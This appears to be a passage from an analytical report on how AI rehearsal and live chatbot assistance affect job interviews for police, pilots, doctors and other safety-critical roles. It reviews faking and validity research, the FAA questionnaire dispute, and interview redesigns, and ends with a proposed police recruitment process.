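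A higher pass mark solves the problem completely only if everyone gains the same amount. In the last row, half the candidates still pass, so the force would notice nothing odd in its pass rate, but the share of unsafe recruits has doubled. Whether unsafe candidates gain more from AI rehearsal is unknown. The earlier experiments on faking give some reason to fear that they do, since the people most willing to fake were less honest on average.

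A force with plenty of applicants is much safer. If it hired only the top tenth of scorers, about 1% of the unsafe candidates would get in. If a random half of the pool rehearsed and raised their scores by one standard deviation, that figure would rise only to about 1.3%. Coaching therefore poses the greatest risk to employers that are short of recruits and take everyone who reaches the standard.

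The interview may also predict conduct less well than it predicts performance in general. If its validity for rule-following were .20, about 34% of the worst 5% on that quality would pass without coaching, and 54% would pass if coaching raised everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The coaching studies of police officers and firefighters in Atlanta did not separate conduct from other performance, so they don't show which figures are closer to the truth. Police psychologists also interview recruits to look for reasons to reject them. The .42 estimate comes from structured interviews about the job and may not hold for a psychologist's interview.

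### What the interview adds in pilot selection

Almost every airline seems to interview its pilots. Broach, Schroeder and Gildea (2019), in *Best Practices in Pilot Selection*, reviewed 15 test batteries and the selection processes of two American and several foreign airlines for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In public documents, they found evidence that the test batteries were reliable and usefully valid, but none on the reliability or validity of the interviews. Airlines may have unpublished studies.

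The interviews mostly cover motivation, personality, social skills and fit with the airline. A candidate can rehearse answers on all of these without becoming a better pilot. Some interviewers also ask about the systems and controls of a particular aircraft, and a candidate who rehearses those answers is mostly learning how the aircraft works.

*Predicting Commercial Pilot Training Performance*, a Norwegian study by Martinussen, Lang-Ree and colleagues, has since provided some of the missing evidence. It followed 188 students whom a university accepted for its aviation degree over ten years. The university had about 131 applicants for every 12 places. It shortlisted them by school grades, gave them paper and computer tests, and sent those who passed to a one-hour semi-structured interview with a psychologist and a pilot. The interviewers rated each candidate's prospects as a student and as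 a pilot.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in later results each stage explained. They added the interview last, so its share included only variation that the tests had not already explained.

| Later result | Paper ability tests | Computer tests | Interview | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation theory exams | 4% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| Extra flying hours needed to finish | 2% | 16% | 0% | 19% |
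| University grades | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) If coaching made this interview worthless, the correlation between the whole selection process and the theory exams would fall from .50 to about .37. Its prediction of extra flying hours, the closest of these measures to actual flying, would hardly change.

The interview may still have some bearing on flying. The researchers had flying-hour records for only about 105 students. The correlation between interview ratings and extra hours was −.15, meaning that students with higher ratings tended to need fewer extra hours. With so few students, the true figure among those accepted could be anywhere from about −.33 to .04. The psychologist had also seen the test results, including a personality profile, and the interviewers used them in their ratings. The 11% therefore doesn't isolate what the conversation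 added, and coaching could not have affected all the information behind the ratings.

The German Aerospace Center, which selects trainee pilots for Lufthansa, interviews applicants at the end of a longer process. Broach and colleagues give the pass rates for one group of 305 applicants: 36% for basic aptitude tests, 87% for tests of coordination, 65% for an assessment centre, 77% for a flight simulator and 73% for the interview. These rates imply that about 48 people reached the interview and 35 passed. If coaching had helped everyone through the interview, the airline would have had about 13 more successful candidates, all of whom had already passed the other four stages.

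The validity of .55 sometimes quoted for the German selection tests comes from a 2014 study by Zierke, which compared about 400 trainees' scores on 11 ability and knowledge tests with whether they passed their training. The figure does not include the interview. Martinussen and colleagues report that the raw correlation was .19, which statistical corrections, including one for range restriction, raised to .55. The corrections are legitimate, but they make it even harder to compare .55 with the .42 for structured interviews.

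Airlines that hire experienced pilots have more evidence to judge them by. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) reports that American airlines relied heavily on prior experience and put little emphasis on aptitude and personality tests. They checked that experience with interviews, background investigations, logbooks, simulators and check flights. A pilot who uses a chatbot to practice describing a difficult landing will still have to make one in the simulator.

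Pilots were preparing for these interviews long before chatbots. Broach and colleagues searched Google for "airline pilot interviews" and got about 728,000 results, including books and pages of "gouge", pilots' slang for the latest inside information. A separate search for interview questions turned up a free list of 836 questions and answers. Companies also sell personal help. Easy Flight Training's *Coaching & Seminars for Pilots*, for instance, advertises one-to-one psychological coaching and realistic mock interviews with instant feedback. A chatbot makes some of this cheaper, so candidates who rehearse with AI should be compared with candidates who had already read the gouge. The added damage may be smaller than in occupations where hardly anyone used to prepare.

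Selection mistakes are expensive even if nobody gets hurt. The European Association for Aviation Psychology cites a 2004 estimate that good selection saves an airline more than €450 for each euro spent on choosing beginners and about €28 for each euro spent on licensed pilots. The estimate covers the whole selection process, and the interview's share of the savings could be small.

### Interviews for specialist medical training

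The evidence for interviews is better in medicine. Doctors applying to train as general practitioners in Australia took a written situational judgement test and a six-station multiple mini-interview, each worth half of the selection score. *The predictive validity of a situational judgement test and multiple-mini interview* (Patterson, Rowett and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of 443 doctors with their results at the end of training.

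The interview correlated .46 with a four-hour clinical exam, in which the doctors handled 14 cases involving consultations with patients and discussions with colleagues. It correlated .20 with a test of clinical decisions and .12 with a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. These figures are uncorrected, so the correlations among all applicants were probably higher. The interview and the written test together explained 29% of the variance in clinical exam scores, compared with 20% for the written test alone.

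A selector who stopped trusting the interview would therefore lose information about how doctors deal with patients. However, the clinical exam resembles the interview, since both move candidates through short face-to-face stations. A candidate who performs well for assessors may do well in both, and neither score measures how she treats patients in everyday practice. Patterson and colleagues call for studies that follow these doctors into practice.

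The same interview did almost no screening. *The validity of a behavioural multiple-mini-interview within an assessment centre* (Roberts, Clark and colleagues, 2014) analysed the scores of 1,382 candidates and found that fewer than 2% would have failed. The interview was meant to rank doctors who already had a medical degree and a licence. Coaching could change which of them got a place, but it could not let many unsafe doctors through, because so few candidates would have failed anyway.

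The interview ranked candidates with only moderate precision, and its six stations together had a reliability of 0.7. On a single question, differences between candidates accounted for 28% of the variance in scores, while interviewers' subjective views, especially of particular candidates, accounted for 40%. This makes the interview vulnerable to the bunching Salgado describes. If coaching halved the real differences between candidates and interviewers still disagreed as much as before, the correlation of .46 with the clinical exam would fall to about .33.

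### Psychological assessments required by law

Some regulators require a separate psychological assessment, in which the interview's role varies. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a French mountainside, killing 150 people. He had suffered from depression several years earlier, according to Medical Xpress' *EU to tighten checks on mental health of pilots* (2018). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) links the rules that followed to the crash and to the French investigators' recommendations.

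*Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018) requires an airline to ensure that its pilots have had a psychological assessment before they start flying its routes. Under EASA's *Annex III to Decision 2018/012/R* (2018), this should cover cognitive abilities, personality, professional competence, and the social skills a crew needs to work together. A psychologist with knowledge of aviation should carry out or oversee the assessment, and the method should be validated. Airlines with no more than 20 full-time staff may use an internal assessment instead.

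EASA's guidance does not mention an interview, but psychologists may include one. In *Psihologijska procjena pilota za operatore*, a Croatian presentation on these assessments, Renić, Vlahek and Stepanić describe using ability tests, personality questionnaires, tests of coordination and attention, and a semi-structured interview. They had assessed about 170 pilots. A pilot could rehearse for the interview and perhaps the questionnaires, but much less easily for a test of coordination.

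The guidance also states that the assessment should not be a clinical evaluation. Although the crash prompted the rule, the assessment is not meant to diagnose an illness like Lubitz's. That task falls to aviation doctors and to support programmes, which let pilots report their own problems or get help from trained colleagues. Coaching for the assessment could hide an unsuitable personality, but better interview questions won't solve the separate problem of pilots who conceal depression from their doctors.

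American nuclear plants use the interview more selectively. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, everyone who wants to enter the protected parts of a plant unescorted must take a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist must also interview those whose scores suggest a disturbance that could make them unreliable, and everyone whose job is critical to safety or security.

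An applicant for a less critical job who gives reassuring answers on the test can therefore avoid the interview. Faking the test is then more useful than rehearsing for the interview, especially if the applicant can take the test alone. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned plants about contractors' employees who had taken the tests unsupervised or at home. Its *Information Notice No. 88-91* (1988) reports that 148 of them retook a test. Of the 100 who already had unescorted access, at least 49 needed a follow-up interview with a psychologist and two lost their jobs.

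The notice does not mention cheating, and some of the 49 may have had worrying scores the first time. But supervising a test is less trouble than having to retest a hundred people who already have access to a nuclear plant. A worker taking the test at home today could ask a chatbot which answers look normal.

The plants also run many checks that an applicant cannot rehearse for. They contact past employers, look at criminal and credit records, verify education, and ask people outside the applicant's family and household whether she is trustworthy. Lying about one's history is enough to lose access. NRC's *Access Authorization* also lists random drug tests and supervisors trained to notice changes in behaviour. A coached interview does less damage here than where the interview is the only check on character.

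### The dispute over the FAA's questionnaire

American air traffic control had a dispute about leaked answers well before chatbots. It concerned a questionnaire rather than an interview, but applicants had to reach a pass mark to go on to the next stage.

In 2014 the FAA introduced a 62-question biographical assessment for aspiring air traffic controllers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit*). Applicants had to pass it before they could take the aptitude test, even if they had graduated from FAA-approved college courses and had already passed that test. They filled it in at home, according to Flying's *FAA Accused of Helping ATC Applicants Cheat*.

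The cheating allegations came from the news channel Fox Business. AVweb's *Congressmen Want Controller Cheating Charges Investigated* reports that the channel said it had a voicemail of a senior FAA official offering selected candidates the answers, and that members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation. The House of Representatives passed an amendment to stop funding the questionnaire. At that point the FAA had not publicly acknowledged any cheating, according to AVweb's *Bill To Cut ATC Test Funding*.

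*Black union lobbied for new air traffic controller test* (Cohen, 2018), an article for a partisan outlet, quotes from a 2016 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Witnesses told the investigators that an association of Black FAA employees had gone through questions with its members and that they had learned which answers to mark. These are witness statements relayed by a television programme and then by Cohen, not an official finding of cheating. A separate audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2017) notes that Congress and others were concerned about the transparency of the new hiring process.

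The lawsuit that the FAA is settling is about racial discrimination, not leaked answers. The plaintiffs claim that the FAA designed the questionnaire to change the racial mix of its recruits, and that fewer than 14% of about 4,000 college-course graduates passed it in 2014. The FAA denies wrongdoing and says it wanted to make hiring more efficient and remove possible barriers to employment. Congress restricted the use of the questionnaire in 2016, and the FAA had dropped it by 2018. On 30 November 2026 the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement, which a judge still has to approve and which does not establish that either side was right. The $68.8 million figure comes from a draft obtained by the *New York Post*.

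The plaintiffs say that applicants got 15 points if their worst school grade was in science and 10 if they had been unemployed for the previous three years, but only two for a pilot's certificate and none for a qualification as a control tower operator. If so, ordinary coaching would have been useless or worse, because a sensible adviser, human or chatbot, would not tell an applicant to stress poor science grades. A strange scoring key is hard to guess, but it gives a huge advantage to anyone who sees leaked answers, and it is hard to defend in court.

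Anyone who got through with leaked answers still had to take the aptitude test. The test may have been a weak safeguard, since government lawyers argued in 2018 that more than 95% of applicants passed it.

### What later safeguards catch, and what they may miss

The FAA's second stage used to be much tougher. Broach and colleagues report that from 1976 to 1992, new controllers went through a nine-week screening programme, in which they learned the rules for directing aircraft without radar and applied them in simulations. Their scores correlated .44 with their later progress in training at traffic control centres, compared with .30 for the written test they had taken earlier. It is hard to bluff through nine weeks of supervised work, but such a programme is far more expensive than an interview, so employers can use it only after rejecting most applicants.

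Safeguards like this are good at finding people who lack skill. Broach and colleagues cite Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447 as crashes in which failures of basic airmanship, such as not knowing how to respond to a stall, played a part. An interviewer would be unlikely to spot that weakness, whether or not the pilot had rehearsed. A simulator session might reveal it, or an instructor might notice it when a student needs extra hours. If a candidate talks her way into a flying school but cannot fly, the most likely result is an expensive failure in training, not a crash.

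Honesty and rule-following are harder to check in training, because trainees know an instructor is watching. A recruit who would falsify a maintenance record or skip a checklist when alone has good reason not to in front of one. Employers can easily dismiss a recruit during probation, but the recruit knows when it ends and can follow the rules until then. Licensing exams test whether candidates know the rules, but candidates who know a rule may still ignore it.

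Most validation studies in aviation would not detect the loss either. Broach and colleagues found that these studies mainly measure success or failure in training. Yet they cite a survey of more than 2,000 Lufthansa pilots in which social factors in the cockpit mattered more for the frequency and handling of safety incidents than individual error or technical problems did. If coaching made an interview worse at identifying arrogant or dishonest pilots, a study that measured performance by training results could still find the interview's validity unchanged.

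In the pass-mark example, 87 unsafe people out of 10,000 applicants passed the interview without coaching, and 173 passed when coaching raised everyone's score by half a standard deviation. Suppose training later catches 80% of unsafe people whose problem is skill and 20% of those whose problem is conduct. If the problem were always skill, 17 unsafe people would reach the job without coaching and 35 with it. If it were always conduct, the figures would be 69 and 138. Both catch rates are guesses, but coaching doubles the number who get through at any such rate, unless the later checks become stricter. The case for worrying about AI rehearsal is therefore strongest where an interview is the main check on character and nobody contacts former employers or watches how people behave once they are trusted.

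Tracing an accident to an AI-coached interview would be very difficult. Investigators would have to find out how the person had prepared years earlier, estimate what she would have scored without the coaching, and show that the employer would then have rejected her. They would also need the interview records, though a pilot may have changed airlines several times since. Training also takes years. A student who rehearsed with ChatGPT for a three-year aviation degree starting in autumn 2023 would have graduated only in 2026, so we could learn very little yet from even a spotless safety record among such pilots.

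## Tests of redesigns that could restore the signal

Employers can change their interviews without waiting for accident records. But a change that blocks live AI assistance may do nothing to prevent rehearsal. Many experiments on redesigned interviews measured only how much candidates admitted to faking, and few checked whether the scores predicted performance better, which is what an employer most needs to know.

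### Telling every candidate what counts

A chatbot can help a candidate guess what quality an interviewer is looking for. An employer can cancel that advantage by naming the quality to all candidates. Klehe and colleagues tested this in two experiments with German students and recent graduates, who had paid a small fee for interview training. The participants applied for an invented trainee job at a car dealer, introduced themselves for five minutes and answered 24 questions, half about past behaviour and half about imaginary situations.

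In the second and larger experiment, 159 people received definitions of the three qualities interviewers would score: systematic planning, leadership and cooperation. The interviewer also named the relevant quality before each question. The other 110 got no help, and afterwards they tried to pick the quality each question measured from a list of eight. They were right 54% of the time for planning, 42% for leadership and 37% for cooperation.

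The informed candidates scored higher on all three qualities, by 0.54 to 0.66 standard deviations. The first experiment, with 123 people and four qualities, produced gains of 0.42 to 0.65. Gains that large matter if only some candidates know the criteria. If half the pool knew them and gained 0.6 standard deviations, an informed candidate would have about a 15% chance of reaching the top tenth, and an uninformed one about 5%.

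Klehe and colleagues measured two kinds of validity. The first, construct validity, is whether an interview measures the qualities it is meant to. If it does, a candidate's answers to two leadership questions should agree more closely than her answers to a leadership question and a planning question. The second, criterion-related validity, is whether interview scores correspond to performance on other tasks, in this case two group discussions and an exercise in organising and scheduling events. Different observers rated that performance before the interviews.

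| Average correlation in the second experiment | Uninformed candidates | Informed candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different type of question | .24 | .29 |
| Different qualities, same type of question | .41 | .39 |
| Interview ratings and performance in the exercises | .24 | .22 |

Construct validity improved. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, could separate the three qualities only among the informed candidates. Even their scores depended more on the type of question than on the quality it was meant to measure.

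Criterion-related validity did not detectably change. Klehe and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Informed candidates misread fewer questions, which removes noise, but their scores no longer depend on working out what a situation demands, a skill that may be useful at work. Overall interview scores correlated about .45 with overall performance in the exercises, but with samples of this size the true correlation could have risen or fallen by about .2.

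The exercises were a stand-in for job performance, and two earlier studies that Klehe and colleagues cite point to the opposite conclusion. In those studies, which used simulations instead of interviews, scores predicted later results better when candidates did not know the criteria. Still, the effect of openness about the criteria on validity has been tested directly, which is not true of most alternatives. The Belgian admissions data also suggest that free official preparation need not make a test less predictive. An employer worried about unequal rehearsal should probably try openness first. It does not prevent live assistance, since a candidate can paste the definitions into the software that is answering for her.

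### Fresh questions

Replacing questions before they leak takes a lot of staff time, but a chatbot can help write new ones. *AI-Generated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Stations for Medical School Admissions* (Hamila, Birchill and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Monash University in Australia, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 17 of the 56 stations for its 2025 intake. Two members of staff independently reviewed each new station, and two senior academics had to agree before the school used it.

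The 824 applicants each went through about six stations, and at each one an interviewer marked five answers from 0 to 4. The average reliability was .82 for the AI-written stations and .81 for the older ones. The average standard deviation of scores was a little over 3 points out of 20 for both kinds. The least reliable station, at .39, was human-written, although only 18 applicants had taken it.

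Reliability here means that the five marks within a station agreed. One interviewer gave all five, so they could agree because she liked the applicant. Hamila and colleagues did not measure whether either kind of station predicted how students later performed. Their results show that a school can produce usable new questions cheaply, but not that the new questions repair any damage from coaching.

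Rotation also makes scores harder to compare. Average marks at individual stations ranged from 11.2 to 17.6, so a school that gives applicants different stations has to adjust for difficulty. The older stations averaged 15.3 and the AI-written ones 14.7. Leaked questions, slightly harder new stations, or chance could explain that gap.

New questions defeat memorised answers but do much less against practised skill. The Monash instruction to Claude was to write a scenario, five questions and notes on what an excellent response looks like. An applicant can type much the same request at home and practise on a new station every evening. The repeat applicants in Sydney improved except where the content was completely new, so schools need to vary the kind of problem, not just the names and setting. Even that fails against live assistance, because a chatbot can answer new questions too.

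### Follow-ups that someone can check

Interviewers who suspect a prepared story usually want to probe it with follow-up questions. In *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview*, Levashina and Campion argue that faking depends on a candidate's capacity, willingness and opportunity. They expected structured interviews to leave less opportunity overall, but thought some components of structure might increase faking. In their later experiment, standard follow-up questions did increase faking, as students took them as hints.

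A question such as "Who was on shift with you, and may we ring them?" gives away less, and a candidate with an invented story has to name somebody who could contradict it. The programming interviews on micro1 are the best evidence that follow-ups can expose empty claims. However, those questions tested knowledge, and there is no correct answer against which to check a story about calming an angry resident.

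Verifiable questions do not seem to deter people from faking. In the first study in *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, 148 people rated what would stop them answering dishonestly in a face-to-face interview. They rated objective, verifiable questions highest, at 4.07 out of 5. But when the researchers described an interview with such questions to other participants, the questions did not reduce their intention to fake. Neither did a friendly interviewer, which 25 people in the first study had suggested, so people are evidently poor at predicting what would keep them honest.

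Those interviews were imagined and nobody was going to ring a referee, so the null result may not hold where the employer does check. The same paper cites a 1992 study of background questionnaires in which real applicants faked verifiable items less. Checking can also catch a lie that the question failed to deter, but an employer that asks for referees' names and never rings them gets neither benefit.

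Specific follow-ups should make live assistance more awkward to use, because the software has to capture the question, produce an answer and stay consistent with what the candidate has already said. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* lists in-call response generators among the tools that applicants now use, so interviewers should not rely on a pause to reveal them.

### Warnings and honesty statements

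Warning applicants against faking is nearly free, and one experiment found that it reduced faking in an interview. In *To Fake or Not to Fake*, Law, Bourdage and O'Neill (2016) interviewed 173 Canadian students for an imaginary job in insurance sales and offered $50 to each of the top three. One group heard that the interview contained questions that could measure honesty. A second heard that honesty was the right thing to do, and a third heard about both the honesty questions and a reward for being honest. A fourth group got no warning.

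Only the first warning reduced admitted faking. Average exaggeration fell from 1.82 to 1.61 on a five-point scale, and outright invention from 1.54 to 1.30. The warned students were less confident that they could fool the interviewer, but no less willing to try. They did not feel more anxious or find the interview less fair.

This evidence is fragile because Law and colleagues compared three warnings on four kinds of faking, and chance could well explain one of the two positive results. The combined warning also mentioned the honesty questions, but did not significantly reduce faking. Two years earlier, Law (2014) had reported in *Examining the Effect of Warning Instructions in the Interview* that three kinds of warning did not appear to influence candidates' impression management.

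Later experiments were mostly discouraging. In *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions*, people imagined an interview with an employer that warned it would check their answers with referees and reject liars. The warning hardly changed their intention to fake, and it made them think worse of the employer. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* tested two warnings in simulated video interviews: that software would analyse candidates' voice and movements, or that the employer would check the content of their answers for signs of dishonesty. Neither reduced faking.

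A test in the Canadian Armed Forces was closer to safety-critical work, though it used a personality questionnaire. In *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment*, Feeney, Goffin and colleagues (2023) asked military trainees to answer as if they were applying to join. Some were warned that the test contained items to detect faking, that recruiters could ring references, and that applicants might have to defend individual answers to an officer. These trainees gave fewer extremely favourable answers than an unwarned group. Appealing to trainees' future careers had no effect, nor did asking them to imagine a combat attack made worse by a colleague who had faked his way into his post.

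The comparison is flawed because the unwarned trainees skipped the role-play and the researchers had encouraged them to be honest. If the warned "applicants" gave fewer extreme answers than people trying to tell the truth, the warning may have made them cautious as well as honest. Feeney and colleagues also gave everyone in a class the same warning, so differences between classes could have affected the result.

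Honesty statements ask candidates to make a promise. Talogy, a vendor, reports that the share of its test takers who used outside help, which included asking family and friends as well as AI, fell from 28% to 13%. But its figures, like those in the 2026 study of warnings, count only what people admitted. Neither result shows that scores became more accurate.

A statement makes the rule clear, which helps because some candidates may not know whether an employer allows a chatbot. It is therefore more useful against live assistance than against rehearsal, which most employers have no reason to forbid.

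### Meeting in person

Interviewing candidates in person, with their phones put away, prevents most live assistance. In the earlier example, where 5% of candidates had live help, this would raise validity from about .38 back to .42. The employer does not have to identify who had help, so it avoids wrongly accusing honest candidates.

Holding interviews in person does nothing about rehearsal, and could even reward it slightly more. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites research in which candidates scored lower in video calls than face to face, partly because they did less to manage the interviewer's impression of them. A candidate who has practised her smile and her opening story may benefit more from them in person.

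Travel is the main drawback of in-person interviews. *Leveraging design thinking to tackle contemporary admissions challenges in health professions education* (Davidson, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes a pharmacy school in North Carolina that moved its interviews online during the pandemic and kept them online afterward. Remote interviews saved candidates money and time off work, and candidates preferred them. An employer could compromise by using video for early stages and meeting only the finalists in person. The in-person score should then count for most of the total, or candidates who had live help in the video stages will keep an advantage.

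The hiring-software company Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that more than half of employers had added an extra human interview (Employment Practices Solutions, *Is That Applicant Real?*, 2026). Holding that interview by video may not solve the problem, because a candidate can read from a second screen to a human as easily as to a recording.

### Work samples and interviews that allow AI

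Good conduct is harder to fake in a simulation than in an interview because the candidate has to demonstrate it rather than just describe it, but preparation can still help. Klehe and colleagues cite two studies of simulated work exercises in which people who knew the criteria performed better, and a third that gave less support for this effect.

Rehearsing for a realistic exercise may also teach the candidate part of the job. If a police applicant practises calming angry people until she can do it with an actor she has never met, she has learned a skill the force can use. A work sample therefore deals with both threats better than a conversation does, provided that live help is blocked.

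Its average validity is .33, lower than the .42 for structured interviews, so replacing the interview with it would usually be a mistake. Using both is safer. If the two correlate at .30, their combined validity for predicting performance would be about .47. If chatbots then reduced the interview's validity to .32, as in the earlier example of levelling, the combined validity would still be about .40.

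Adding the work sample would also improve screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 police applicants, if the force passed half of the total, about 122 of the 500 unsafe applicants would pass with the weakened interview alone, compared with about 92 if the work sample were added. The figure of 92 holds only if the work sample keeps its full validity, which depends on using a new scenario each time and on assessors who have not seen the interview scores.

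Another approach is to give every candidate the same AI tool and score how well they use it. Ted Kinney, who heads research at Talogy, expects employers eventually to see AI use in assessments as standard practice. Scoring AI use makes sense if the employee will have the same tool at work. For a police analyst, it could test the ability to notice when a chatbot has misread a crime report. It is less suited to testing how a patrol officer would respond to a man with a knife, because the officer will not have time to consult a chatbot.

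At the North Carolina pharmacy school, staff and students came up with about 76 ideas for admissions in a two-hour workshop. Having candidates evaluate an AI's response to a scenario got seven votes, technology to block the internet during interviews got ten, and a writing task at the end of the interview day got thirteen. Davidson and colleagues note that the workshop did not test these ideas.

The critique task is weak if candidates do it at home, because they can have a second chatbot criticise the first. Even under supervision, giving everybody a strong model may cause the bunching that Salgado predicted. An employer could reduce that risk by recording each candidate's own judgement before she consults the AI, then scoring what she accepts, rejects and checks.

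### What detection costs

Detection software can detect only live assistance. It cannot detect that a candidate practised for two weeks before sitting the interview alone, although a program that counts fluency as a sign of assistance may flag her anyway.

Suppose 1,000 candidates sit a video interview and 50 of them have live help. If detection software catches 85% of those 50, the rate Fabric gives for its own product, and wrongly flags an assumed 10% of honest candidates, it will flag about 43 people who cheated and 95 who did not. An employer that rejects everyone flagged will turn away more than two honest candidates for each one who cheated.

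Human judgement is no better. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites a study in which interviewers spotted only 12% to 18% of faking tactics. In another study, coders checked transcripts against 14 signs of truthfulness and classified answers correctly at most 63.4% of the time. The researchers said the method was not ready for employers to use.

Some employers nevertheless penalize candidates they believe have cheated. Deloitte warns in its *Integrity guidance* that it will remove candidates from selection "if we believe you have used AI" against the rules, and that it may report them to their university. This may deter cheating, but an honest student accused by mistake could lose the job and also face serious consequences at university.

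A better use of a flag is to trigger a second, supervised interview. In the example, that means 138 extra interviews, which is expensive but gives the 95 honest people a chance to clear themselves. If the employer would have to do this often, it might as well interview all its finalists in person and do without the software.

### Candidates who need the practice

Even if an employer could stop candidates from rehearsing, doing so would be unfair to some of them. Law and colleagues cite research in which more anxious candidates got lower interview scores. Suppose nerves lower the scores of a tenth of candidates by one standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to the job. By the formula for partial uptake, validity falls from .42 to .40. A nervous candidate has a 1.3% chance of reaching the top tenth, compared with 11% for everybody else. If practising with a chatbot cured the nerves, the interview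 would become both fairer and more accurate.

Non-native speakers can benefit in the same way. Drawing on their experience of recruiting scientists, Kamerlin and Ratcliff (2025) write in the opinion piece *Using AI to prepare for academic interviews* that a chatbot in voice mode can be a helpful mock interviewer. They also warn that candidates who memorise its answers sound "artificial and wooden". Their advice fits the distinction between practising delivery and reciting a script.

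Whether a disadvantage is irrelevant depends on the job. An air traffic controller has to speak clearly under pressure, so an interviewer may fairly score that skill. A maintenance engineer who hesitates in her third language may be excellent at finding cracks, and interviewers who mark her down for hesitating add noise to her score.

Several of the redesigns could hurt the candidates whom rehearsal helps. Surprise questions and timed tasks are harder for people who are anxious or need longer to process speech, and Davidson and colleagues raise this concern about live tasks. Travel can be a serious obstacle for a wheelchair user. Detection software may also mistake the use of assistive technology for cheating. For example, a program that tracks eye movements could flag a deaf candidate who is reading live captions, because the movements could closely resemble those of someone reading out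 answers.

Employers can handle much of this by offering adjustments before the interview and asking candidates only what they need. Being open about the criteria and providing free practice material also help, because they give a nervous applicant with no contacts in the service the kind of preparation a chief inspector's daughter would already have had.

### The options compared

| Redesign | Against rehearsal | Against live assistance | What tests have measured |
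|---|---|---|---|
| Same information and preparation for everyone | Evens out the advantage | No effect | Higher scores, better construct validity, no clear change in prediction of simulated work |
| New questions | Defeats memorised answers, but not practised skill | No effect | Reliability and spread of scores |
| Checkable follow-ups | May expose invented stories | May make it harder | Intentions to fake, which did not fall |
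| Warnings and honesty statements | Little effect | May deter some people | Admitted faking or outside help, with mixed results |
| Meeting in person | No effect, or slightly rewards it | Prevents most of it | Scores and impression management, compared with video calls |
| Supervised work samples | Practice may build real skill | Prevents most of it | Validity, averaging .33, mostly before chatbots |
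| Allowing AI and scoring its use | Candidates can practise for it | Makes it part of the test | A workshop proposed it without testing it |
| Detection software | No effect | Catches some users and flags honest people | Mostly flag rates, without rates of false alarms |

Openness and supervised work samples have the best evidence, and they complement each other. Meeting in person works simply enough that an employer can reasonably adopt it on logic alone. Warnings and detection software are much weaker and should not be the main defence in jobs where a bad appointment can cause a death.

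### A proposal for recruiting police officers

The following process is a proposal that combines measures researchers have mostly studied separately. The weights in the fifth step are a matter of judgement.

1. **Preparation.** The force publishes the qualities it will score, the scale, and old questions with good and bad sample answers. Every applicant gets the same free practice session. The force states that applicants may rehearse with a chatbot, must not invent experiences, and must sit the assessment alone.
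2. **Interview.** Shortlisted applicants come to an assessment centre and hand in their devices. Two interviewers ask eight questions, at least half of them new that season, and score each answer separately before they confer. For past events, they ask who else was there and what record exists.
3. **Work samples.** Each applicant deals with an angry resident, played by an actor, and then writes a short report of what happened. In a second exercise, a "colleague" asks her to leave an awkward fact out of a report. Assessors who have not seen her interview scores mark both.
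4. **Checks.** Before making an offer, the force picks one episode from the interview and asks a referee about it, along with the usual vetting. If the accounts differ, the applicant gets a chance to explain, since memories differ too.
5. **Decision.** The interview counts for half the score and the work samples for the other half. A high total cannot make up for a proven lie or a failed vetting check.
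6. **Adjustments.** Applicants can ask for written questions, extra time, captions or help with travel. Interviewers do not mark accent or nervousness, although the force separately tests whether an applicant can make herself understood over a radio.

Rehearsal will still raise some interview scores under this process, but an applicant who has only learned to talk well also has to get past an actor, a written report and a phone call to someone who has worked with her. The second exercise is probably the easiest for applicants to see through. Hardly any will agree to falsify a report while an assessor is watching, so it may be a better test of how an applicant handles a colleague than of her honesty. The force will have to judge honesty mainly from vetting, the referee and what colleagues notice after she joins.
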